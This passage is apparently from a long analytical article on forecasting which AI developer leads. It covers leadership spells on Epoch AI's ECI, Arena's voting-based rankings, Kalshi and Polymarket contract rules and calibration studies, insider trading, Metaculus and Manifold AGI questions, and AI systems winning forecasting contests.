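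These revisions can change who is ahead today, but they move the long-run share by only a few points. The choice of period matters more. Over the last five spells, which began with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI led on 247 of 382 days, and its estimated share falls to 65%. Five spells are too few to show a lasting change, but they give at least some support for a figure well below 83% to a forecaster who thinks Anthropic's rise is permanent.

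Measurement error also makes most of these changes of leader uncertain. In eight of the nine changes up to June 2026, the new leader's margin was less than three points and its score was statistically compatible with the old leader's. Only o1-mini's lead in September 2024 was clearly larger than the uncertainty. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in the lead by scoring 0.3 points higher. If that counts as a tie, OpenAI's first spell in the lead runs until June 2024 and lasts 464 days. Epoch AI notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Still, one model can be more likely to be the better one even when the two models' intervals overlap. Both took many of the same tests, so some of the error affects them equally and cancels out in a comparison.

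The chain also assumes that a lead is no more likely to end after five months than after one week. If that were true, the standard deviation of OpenAI's spells in the lead would be about as large as their average of 204 days, but for the first five it was about 100 days. This is probably because developers launch major models several months apart, so a rival launch becomes more likely as a lead goes on. A forecaster who knows that a rival is about to launch a flagship should put the leader's daily risk of losing the lead well above the average, and lower it just after the rival has launched one and fallen short.

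### Whether one scale is fair to Claude

Critics of the ECI argue that it underrates what Anthropic's Claude models do well. Epoch AI found that the strongest pattern in its benchmark scores was general capability, meaning that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. The second pattern, which Epoch nicknamed "Claudiness", separated Claude models from the others. Claude models did better on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, and worse on mathematics and images than their general capability would predict. The ECI gives each model a single score, which reflects general capability but leaves out most of this second pattern.

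How much this lowers Claude's score depends on the mix of tests. An index with many mathematics benchmarks and few agentic ones would rank Claude models too low for someone who wants an agent, and the opposite mix would rank them too high. This matters for AGI because agentic work is probably more relevant to automating research than reading charts is. If so, counting the days OpenAI led the ECI could overstate its progress on the abilities that matter most.

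By September 2026 the old pattern was much less clear. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two models on nine tests with similar conditions, and Astra won five. Astra led on workflow automation and two command-line agent tests, the kind of work on which Claude used to stand out. Fable 5.1 won on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 65% to 57%. In November, Fable 5.2 took the ECI record by five points despite the index's mix of tests. Among changes of developer with published scores, that was the largest margin since o1-mini.

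The choice of index can matter more than any bias within one. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored xAI's Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol equally, at 61 points each. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 was almost five points behind Sol, or about four months at the current pace of progress. OpenAI led the ECI for 67 days that autumn but never led the Artificial Analysis index alone, where Astra at best tied with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 took the lead on that index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS, yet Google never led the ECI that autumn. Most betting contracts use a third ranking, Arena's.

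### Developers that have never led

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the ECI. xAI came closest among the other developers in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored 146.91 against 147.51 for OpenAI's o3-pro. That gap is smaller than several of the margins by which developers have taken the lead, so it is partly bad luck that xAI has never led.

No Chinese developer has come that close. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and found the last date when the leading American model scored at most one point higher. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

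Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so estimates of the open-weight lag are similar. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and eight points behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. The four-month estimate uses a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the index. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

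The September scores give a more recent estimate of China's lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.33. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 133 days before Kimi K3's release. The lag grows daily until the follower releases a better model, and by 1 September it had reached 180 days. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 93 days, but it uses a different index, so the apparent halving may partly reflect the change of index.

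Moonshot can improve faster than the frontier for a while. Kimi K3 scored 6.3 points more than Kimi K2.6, released 87 days earlier, while the frontier's trend rises by about 3.3 points in that time. At those rates, Moonshot would have caught up around mid-December 2026, but the frontier rose faster than its trend. In September, Epoch AI's trend line implied a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range up to about 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range.

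Trailing on one date is still weak evidence about whether a developer can lead later. In the same September scores, Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3, less than two months before Google's comeback with Gemini 4 Carbon. Unlike Moonshot, however, Google had led before.

The lead has changed developers 11 times in the record, each time going to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next change goes to a developer other than these three is 1/13, or about 8%. That is the combined chance for Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, Meta and all other developers.

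## Kalshi and Polymarket: betting on the best AI model

On 24 November 2026, traders on the exchange Polymarket gave Google a 97% chance of having the best AI model at the end of that month. Anthropic came second at 1.5%, although its Claude Fable 5.2 had set the ECI record two weeks earlier. Polymarket settles the contract using Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes and in which Google models then held the top three places, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Prices set months ahead have been much less accurate. In mid-August, traders on Kalshi, the largest federally licensed American exchange, gave Anthropic a 66% chance of being first on Arena at the end of 2026, but Google's return to the top has since made that unlikely.

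### What the contracts pay on

Kalshi and Polymarket will both check Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December, Kalshi at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon, so they could pay out on different developers if the lead changes in between. Both exchanges use the ranking without style control, Arena's statistical correction for voters' tendency to favour long answers with headings and lists. Arena applies the correction by default, so a trader who opens the page may see a different ranking from the one that settles the contracts. A separate contract for the end of 2025, listed in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, used the default setting.

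Kalshi first ranks models by Rank (UB), which is one plus the number of models that beat a given model by more than the margin of error. Several models often share first place, so Kalshi breaks ties by Arena score, then by number of votes and finally by earlier release date, according to the rules in Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. The model with the highest score always shares first place, because no model can be significantly better than it, and it then wins the tie-break. Polymarket also breaks ties by score, but finally by alphabetical order, which would favour Anthropic over Google and Google over OpenAI.

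The year-end contracts and Polymarket's monthly contracts pay out based on which company comes first, but Kalshi's monthly contracts pay out only if a specific named model does. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first. Everyone who had bet on one of them and held the contract until it settled lost, even if they had picked the right company.

Kalshi's market on the best coding model at the end of 2026, which uses the LiveBench benchmark, has a similar gap. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in August that all nine company contracts would pay nothing if an unlisted company won. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth at the time. Anthropic's model led by two points, and traders were offering nearly 60 cents for its contract. But an eight-member panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35%, compared with 37% for OpenAI and 9.5%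 for an unlisted company.

These contracts depend on a published number, which leaves less to interpretation than some other bets do. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* reports that when the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, Polymarket paid out bets that she would perform, while Kalshi interpreted its own rules more narrowly.

### How a trade sets a price

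Every trade on Kalshi matches a maker, who offers to buy Yes or No at a chosen price, with a taker, who accepts the offer. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a contract from May 2025 on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.3%. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents, so buying both would have cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1. Kalshi's page showed a probability of 28% because the last trade was at 28 cents.

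A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could have offered 30 cents for Yes, which others would have seen as a chance to buy No for 70 cents. If somebody had accepted, the displayed probability would have changed to 30%. A trader who wanted to buy immediately could have paid 32 cents, but only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at that price, and the rest of a larger order would have cost 33 cents each.

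With several contenders, the displayed prices can add up to more than 100%. In mid-May 2026, Kalshi's prices for the best AI at the end of the year were 59% for Anthropic, 18.5% for Google, 17.8% for OpenAI, 7.2% for xAI and 3.9% for Meta, according to Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. The total is 106.4%. The simplest correction is to divide each price by the total, which lowers Anthropic to 55%. This probably lowers the favourite's price too much, because long shots tend to be the most overpriced.

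Some displayed prices reflect no trading. In late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed DeepSeek at 2 cents on Polymarket's year-end contract, with nothing traded. It also showed a contract for "Company B", a placeholder, at 50 cents.

Even in a busy market, the price may differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders stake all their money on the side they prefer. In that model, when the price is p, the average belief could be anywhere from p² to 2p − p², so a price of 70 cents could reflect an average belief anywhere from 49% to 91%. Later work found that the price equals the average belief if traders limit their bets in a particular way and their beliefs are spread symmetrically.

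### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the names. Only votes cast before that point count, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026). Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model a score, R. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is then

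1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, followed by two other Gemini models, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. By this formula, voters choosing between Carbon and Argon would prefer Carbon 51.6% of the time. Using only direct contests between the two, Arena would need about 4,000 votes to distinguish that from an even split.

Models have nevertheless stayed first on Arena for longer than on the ECI, where the median stay since GPT-4 was about seven weeks. In Kalshi's monthly results, compiled by DeFi Rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first at the end of August, September and October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro was first at the end of the next three months. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were then first at the end of every month from February through June 2026. Voters probably notice little difference between strong models on everyday requests, so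 a new model can do much better on hard benchmarks without overtaking the leader on Arena.

Companies' leads have lasted longer still. Google won every monthly Polymarket contract from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October 2026. The table below shows how often the company in first place at the end of one month was also first at the end of a later month.

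| Months ahead | Same company first | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| 3 | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 of 9 | 22% |

These periods overlap, and the lead changed companies only twice in the record, so the six-month figure in particular is very uncertain. Still, the record shows that a lead on Arena is a far more reliable guide to who will lead in a month than in six months.

### Private testing and unequal data

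*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. Arena let them test many unreleased models privately and publish only the results they chose. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

If 27 variants were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of eight points, the best-scoring variant would score about 16 points above its true level on average, a larger margin than Carbon's lead over Argon. Developers can also tune a variant to voters' taste. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena in April 2025, but the version that Meta released ranked 32nd.

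Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers can train on this data. In one experiment, training on more of it improved results on similar prompts by up to 112%.

Arena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that the process was not unfair to others just because one developer chose to submit more. It also objected that the 112% figure came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by an AI model, rather than from Arena's human votes. Both objections have some merit. Luck in private tests also matters less after release if Arena scores the model on new votes. Tuning for voters' taste is a more lasting problem, because new voters are likely to share that taste.

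An advantage for large developers just gives bettors another reason to bet on them. It matters more to someone who uses Arena to judge which company is closest to AGI, because a developer can raise its score without making its model more capable.

### Prices through 2026

The table gives prices for the company with the top Arena model at the end of 2026. A dash marks a missing price.

| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
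|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Kalshi | – | 51% | – | 24% |
| Early February | Kalshi | – | 48% | 14% | – |
| March | Kalshi | 48% | – | – | – |
| 3 April | Kalshi | 51% | 26% | 15% | – |
| Mid-May | Kalshi | 59% | 18.5% | 17.8% | 7.2% |
| Mid-June | Polymarket | 67% | 15% | 11% | 2.5% |
| Late July | Polymarket | – | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| 14 August | Kalshi | 66.2% | – | 14.5% | 9.4% |

Google began the year as the favourite. Solflare showed it at 51% in January, and Octagon AI still had it at 48% in early February. Anthropic then took first place on Arena. By March, traders gave it a 97% chance of being first at the end of that month, 57% for June and 48% for December, according to PredictMarketCap's *AI Race Prediction Markets*. Traders were confident that Anthropic would still lead at the end of March but expected rivals to release better models later in the year.

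Anthropic's price in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* market had risen to 67% by mid-June. It was almost the same in August, after the US government had forced the company to withdraw its newest models for part of June. The August figure deserves more weight because traders had exchanged $8.72 million on Kalshi's contract by then, while Polymarket's June price was based on only $11,618 of trading.

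A price of 66% was high compared with Arena's record. In eight cases up to July 2026, the company in first place was also first four months later only four times. A forecaster who started from that 50% base rate would have needed good reasons to go as high as 66%.

Traders had turned back to Google by autumn. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (商傳媒, 2026) reported that on 13 October, Polymarket's end-of-October contract gave Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. Google won. If it also won November, as the 97% price suggests, the leading company will have kept first place in 13 of 15 monthly comparisons. Laplace's rule then gives Google a 14/17, or about 82%, chance of being first at the end of December. Anyone who bought Anthropic at 66 cents in August and kept the contract will probably lose their money.

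### Why OpenAI led the ECI but traded below 1%

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the ECI record on 13 October, when traders gave OpenAI almost no chance of winning the Arena contract. The ECI and Arena had different leaders at 11 of the 15 month-ends from August 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI led the ECI at all 11 of those, but did not lead Arena at any of the 15. At the other four, both measures had the same leader, which was Google once and Anthropic three times.

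Most of the ECI's benchmarks have checkable answers, whereas Arena's voters choose between two replies to their own requests. When both replies look correct, they may choose on tone or layout. Style matters more for the contracts because they use the ranking without style control. Voters don't see the models' names, so OpenAI gets no advantage from the popularity of ChatGPT, whose app, as Lance! noted, reached a billion monthly users in May 2026.

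Traders also price in expected launches. A contract bought in mid-October pays on the ranking at the end of the month, so the 70% price was a forecast of Google's position about two and a half weeks later, not a judgement that Google was already ahead. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon was leading the Artificial Analysis index as well.

OpenAI's August price of 14.5% for being first at year-end looks too high given this record. OpenAI had been first at none of the previous 12 month-ends, so Laplace's rule gives it a 1/14 chance, or about 7%. In January, Kalshi traders were even more optimistic, giving OpenAI a 54% chance and xAI a 65% chance of having a top-ranked model at some point in 2026. Neither was first at any month-end through October, although one could have led briefly between those dates.

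### How earlier prices turned out

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first on Arena at the end of 2025. OpenAI was the favourite when Kalshi opened its contract for that date in November 2024, according to *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025). xAI released Grok 3 early in 2025, and for two weeks in March traders priced xAI at 35%, above both OpenAI and Google. *Best AI at the End of 2025?* (Powerdrill, 2025) reports a price of about 40% for Google in August. Google passed 91% only after Gemini 3 came out in November.

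Traders then overestimated how long Google would stay ahead. In late December 2025 they gave it a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June, but Anthropic led on both dates.

| Price from | Deadline | Company | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | December 2025 | xAI | 35% | Lost |
| August 2025 | December 2025 | Google | 40% | Won |
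| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google | 74% | Lost |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google | 65% | Lost |
| March 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic | 57% | Won |

If all five prices had been accurate probabilities, we would expect about 2.7 of these companies to have won. Two did, and chance could easily explain the difference. The two failed bets on Google were also nearly the same bet, because both depended on whether a rival would overtake it early in 2026.

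### What 70 cents and 2 cents have meant

Testing whether prices are well calibrated takes far more contracts than have been offered on AI. Bürgi and colleagues analysed 46,282 Kalshi contracts on all subjects, from 2021 to April 2025. They recorded 313,972 prices, counting both Yes and No, at the close and at daily intervals up to ten days earlier.

Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as markets neared their close. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while people who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. It affected both makers and takers, though takers did worse. There was some evidence that the bias had weakened over time.

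A 70-cent favourite close to its deadline therefore had a slightly better than 70% chance of winning. Buyers' 60% loss on a 2-cent outsider implies a true chance of just under 1%, even after allowing for Kalshi's fee. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Kalshi's whole-cent pricing also contributes, because a contract on a company with a one-in-a-thousand chance cannot trade below 1 cent.

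Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, covered longer periods, using 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le estimated a slope, b, that converts the odds implied by a price into the odds at which events actually happened:

true odds = (price odds)^b

This version leaves out a small adjustment for any general tilt towards Yes or No. A slope of 1 means prices are accurate, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. For a price of 70 cents more than a month ahead, the price odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Raising them to the power of 1.32 gives odds of 3.06, or a probability of 75%.

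| | 70-cent favourite | 2-cent outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Price taken literally | 70% | 2% |
| Bürgi and colleagues, last ten days | slightly over 70% | just under 1% |
| Le, more than a month ahead | 75% | about 0.6% |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because Le's main analysis excluded prices below 5 cents. Still, both studies support cutting outsiders' prices by more than half. In mid-June, Polymarket's year-end contract priced Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance at about 1% each. Their combined chance was probably 1% or 2%, rather than the 5% those prices add up to.

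The correction for favourites is less certain because it varies by subject. More than a month ahead, Le's slopes ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, so a 70-cent price could imply a probability anywhere from 69% to 81%. Le had no separate category for AI contracts. One explanation for the bias is that buyers have to tie up their money for months until the contract pays, which discourages them from bidding a favourite up to its full value. That should apply to AI too, but Le's average correction would have made one bad forecast slightly worse by raising Google's 74% for March 2026 to 80%.

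The bias can also run the other way. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability studied Kalshi's prices for 645 primary elections and found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than their prices implied. Kalshi has pointed to its record in that year's midterms, when its favourites won or were leading in 479 of 487 races, according to *Kalshi Prediction Markets Dominate 2026 Election Forecasting Accuracy* (Head Topics, 2026). That count doesn't establish that the prices were right, because if most of the favourites had traded at 99 cents, 479 would be slightly too few.

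### Trading on inside knowledge

A developer's employees may know when its next model will launch and, after private testing on Arena, roughly how it will score. Kalshi bars trading by anyone with important non-public information and by employees of the organisation whose ranking settles the contract.

In December 2025 a group of traders won more than $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. Kubinec doubted they were insiders, asking why anybody would risk a job at such a valuable company for a few thousand dollars. But according to a February 2026 report in Wired, at least one employee did take this kind of risk, and OpenAI dismissed them for using its confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket.

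Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want accurate forecasts. If a company's contract costs 30 cents and an employee knows that a much better model will launch next week, the employee will keep buying until the price is close to the true probability. Everyone who reads the price then learns something without access to the company.

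The main argument against this is that makers lose money whenever an insider accepts their offers. They can protect themselves by offering worse prices or leaving, which makes the market less accurate when no insider is trading. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) says that markets become more accurate as more people bet, both in theory and in practice. Participation in the AI contracts may already be falling. Trading in Polymarket's monthly contract fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026. An insider may also be able to influence the result, for instance by delaying a launch until after the ranking is checked.

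There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices were less accurate on large trades than on small ones, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if large bets came mostly from well-informed traders. Le suggests that confident partisans on opposite sides were cancelling each other out. Le found no such gap in sports and no clear one in Polymarket's political markets, and did not test AI contracts separately.

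Inside knowledge probably improves prices most in the days before a launch. Employees may know next month's release schedule, but they know much less about what their rivals will have ready in six months. Google and Anthropic have built internal markets in which employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. These markets can use what employees know without making outside traders lose money, but outside forecasters can't see the prices.

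## Metaculus and Manifold: who will build AGI first

In June 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 33% chance of building the first AGI, ahead of Anthropic at 26% and OpenAI at 22%. That month, bettors on Polymarket thought Anthropic was more than four times as likely as Google to have the top model on Arena at the end of the year. The two forecasts are compatible, because AGI may be years away and a lead on Arena rarely lasts that long. But only 78 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast, and the question could take decades to resolve.

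### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025 and closes on 31 December 2075. Each user divides 100% among several named companies and "Other", and the site combines the answers into a community forecast.

| Date | Forecasters | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 58 | 32.7% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 26.1% |
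| November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% |
| June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

Anthropic's share rose 8.7 points between Metaculus' November and June forecasts. Only about two of those points came from Alphabet and the rest from smaller contenders, while OpenAI's share barely moved. Forecasters had therefore mainly become more confident that one of the three leading developers would win.

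In the second half of 2026, Metaculus counted 98 forecasters on this question and about 1,900 on its question about the date of AGI. With so few forecasters on this question, small changes in the average mean little. If individual answers for one company have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 78 answers has a standard error of about 1.7 points. By that standard, Alphabet's changes could easily be noise, but Anthropic's rise is too large to be noise.

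Metaculus' best-known test of AGI comes from its date question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). A single system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a person asks questions designed to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a model car from instructions, show expertise in many fields and explain its actions, as The Decoder outlined in 2023. Forecasters who apply this test to the developer question have a reason to favour Alphabet, which has worked on robots for years, over Anthropic, which could automate all office work and still fail the test.

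Some people think even Metaculus' strong AGI test is too easy. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders estimate a 76% chance that the system that passes will not be general enough for the market's author to call it AGI.

### Manifold's markets and their rules

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and any user can create a market and write its rules. In November 2025, OpenAI, together with Microsoft, was the favourite at 29% in *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, with Google at 24% and Anthropic at 12%. In April 2025, the same market had OpenAI at 31%, Google at 20% and Anthropic at 16%.

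To win this market, a developer must reveal its AGI publicly, through a demonstration, a paper or other verifiable evidence. A developer that kept its AGI secret could lose to one that built its own later. If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the market resolves to whichever developer has made the most progress. Metaculus' latest forecast of when AGI will arrive implies a roughly even chance of this, so the outcome may well depend on someone's judgment of which developer is closest.

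The Information reported in late 2025 that traders in two other Manifold markets instead considered Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, the most likely to develop AGI first. Differences in the rules may explain some of this disagreement, but traders also have little reason to bring the prices of similar markets into line because they bet with play money.

The rules' effect is clearest when a market can resolve on a developer's own announcement. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave OpenAI a 12% chance of officially announcing before 2027 that it had achieved AGI, Anthropic and xAI 11% each, and Google DeepMind 10%. xAI was probably not as close to AGI as Anthropic, but it may well have been as likely to announce it. Greg Brockman's statement in September that OpenAI had reached AGI may not count, because he stated it only as a personal belief.

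Some markets are too poorly specified to use. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* resolves Yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, although its title suggests a choice between them. Its price of 60%, set by three traders, therefore doesn't indicate which country is ahead. The result of Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, where OpenAI stood at 32% in April 2025, depended on the market creator's judgement.

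### Do the forecasts fit together?

Metaculus has separate questions about what kind of organisation will build the first AGI. In the second half of 2026, forecasters gave an 87% chance to a group within a for-profit company and 11% to one within a government project. A university stood at 4% in 2024, on a question by the user MaxR, and a non-profit stood at 8% in July 2025. These probabilities add up to 110%, but the categories overlap. For example, a company could build AGI as part of a government project, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI.

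Forecasters seem to give companies lower odds when they see the alternatives side by side. On Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), they gave a for-profit company a 76% chance in July 2025, compared with 90% on the separate AGI question. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, so the two questions are about slightly different events, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain the 14-point gap.

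The 87% fits poorly with the forecast for individual developers, in which Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined 81% in June. If all three count as for-profit companies, only six points remain for all other companies, including xAI, Meta, Moonshot and start-ups that don't exist yet, compared with 13 for governments, universities and other non-companies. Yet Metaculus forecasters also thought there was about a 50% chance that at least two new AI labs would become leading labs before 2030. Either the 87% is too low or the 81% is too high.

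Metaculus' median date for the launch of a Manhattan-style or Apollo-style AGI project is February 2028, more than two years before its median date for AGI. That can be consistent with only an 11% chance that a government project builds AGI first, if such a project starts too late to catch up with the companies.

### Why the date changes the winner

Today's leader has a better chance of building AGI first if AGI arrives soon. Over ten years, rivals can overtake the leader, new companies can form and a different method may replace the current one. A forecast of the winner therefore depends on a forecast of the date, and Metaculus's date forecast has changed a lot.

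| Forecast made | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median date on Metaculus had moved later by three years by October 2025. It had hardly changed by June 2026, when it was February 2033, but it then moved earlier by more than two years.

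To see how this affects the choice of winner, suppose the current leader has a 50% chance of being first if AGI arrives before November 2030 and a 20% chance if it arrives later, when the field is more open. (These two figures are invented.) If p is the chance that AGI arrives before November 2030, the leader's overall chance is

p × 50% + (1 − p) × 20%

Under the latest date forecast, p is 50% and the leader's chance is 35%. Under the June forecast, p is about 35%, interpolating linearly between its 25% and 50% dates, and the leader's chance is 30.5%. The change in the date forecast alone raises the leader's chance by 4.5 points, with no change in anyone's opinion of any developer.

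The same reasoning suggests what forecasters might believe about the later period. In June they gave developers outside the top three a 19% chance of building AGI first, and they put half of their probability for AGI before February 2033. Suppose these outsiders have only an 8% chance if AGI arrives before that date, the same as the earlier estimate of their chance of taking the lead next on the ECI. Their chance if it arrives later must then be 30% for the average to be 19%.

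Expert surveys with other definitions give much later dates, which would favour outsiders more. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050, with AGI defined as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. If p were only 10%, the leader's chance in the example would fall to 23%. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI in 2027 but, as Lee points out, did not define the term, so nobody can score the prediction properly.

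### Waiting ten years for a dollar

At 5% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 61 cents today (1/1.05¹⁰). A contract with a 30% chance of paying that dollar is therefore worth about 18 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would put the chance at 18%.

Two people who agree on the probability would not trade. The exchange has to collect a full dollar from the two sides to guarantee the payout. If both think the chance is 30%, the buyer of Yes will pay at most 18 cents and the buyer of No at most 43 cents, which leaves them 39 cents short. They can trade only if their probabilities differ by at least about 63 percentage points, for example if one believes 85% and the other 22%.

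Pricing errors also last longer when a contract takes years to resolve. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and a well-informed trader knows that the true chance is 35%. Buying it gives an expected profit of 17%, but over ten years that is only 1.6% a year, less than a savings account might pay, so the trader won't buy enough to correct the price. Good forecasters can earn much more elsewhere. Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch had made 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and early September 2026.

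Metaculus users don't stake money, so they avoid the interest problem, but they are still scored only when a question resolves. Metaculus's own date forecast puts a 25% chance on that happening after October 2036. Forecasters who want a good record therefore have more reason to work on questions about next month. The delay can't fully explain why so few people forecast the winner, though, since 1,900 people have forecast the date, which takes just as long to score.

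### Ways to score forecasters sooner

An exchange could pay interest on the money it holds. At 5%, the stakes in the ten-year example would grow as fast as money in a bank, and small disagreements would again be enough for a trade. But traders who can earn more than that on short contracts would still have no reason to switch to long ones, and both sides would still have to trust the exchange to exist in ten years.

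Short-term proxy questions replace the distant event with a nearer one that seems related to it. In January 2026, users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave Google a 41% chance of being first on the Arena leaderboard on 13 November, compared with 20% for OpenAI and 13% for Anthropic. Google's models led at the end of October and again on 24 November, so Google was probably first on 13 November too. This question resolved in less than a year, but using the result to forecast AGI requires an estimate of how much more likely the Arena leader is than its rivals to build AGI first. No past case can provide a basis for that estimate, and the choice of proxy affects the forecast, since the ECI and Arena often have different leaders.

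A site could also score today's forecasts against the community's later ones. Someone who gave Anthropic 25% in November 2025 would have earned a good score in June 2026, when the community reached 26%. But this rewards people for predicting the crowd. If the crowd is wrong about AGI, someone who disagrees with it may keep losing points until AGI arrives, while the others can score well by agreeing with one another.

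The score also depends on when the site takes the later forecast. A person who said in early 2025 that AGI would arrive in 2030 would have looked about three years too early that October and almost exactly right in the second half of 2026, though nothing had happened in between to settle the question. A large crowd makes it harder for a few users to move the later forecast in their own favour, but the question about who will build AGI first does not have a large crowd.

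### What AI forecasters add

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI winning that cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

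The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

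Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a contest between ten of Metaculus' professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually. The best systems and the best people are now probably about equally good at questions that resolve within a few months.

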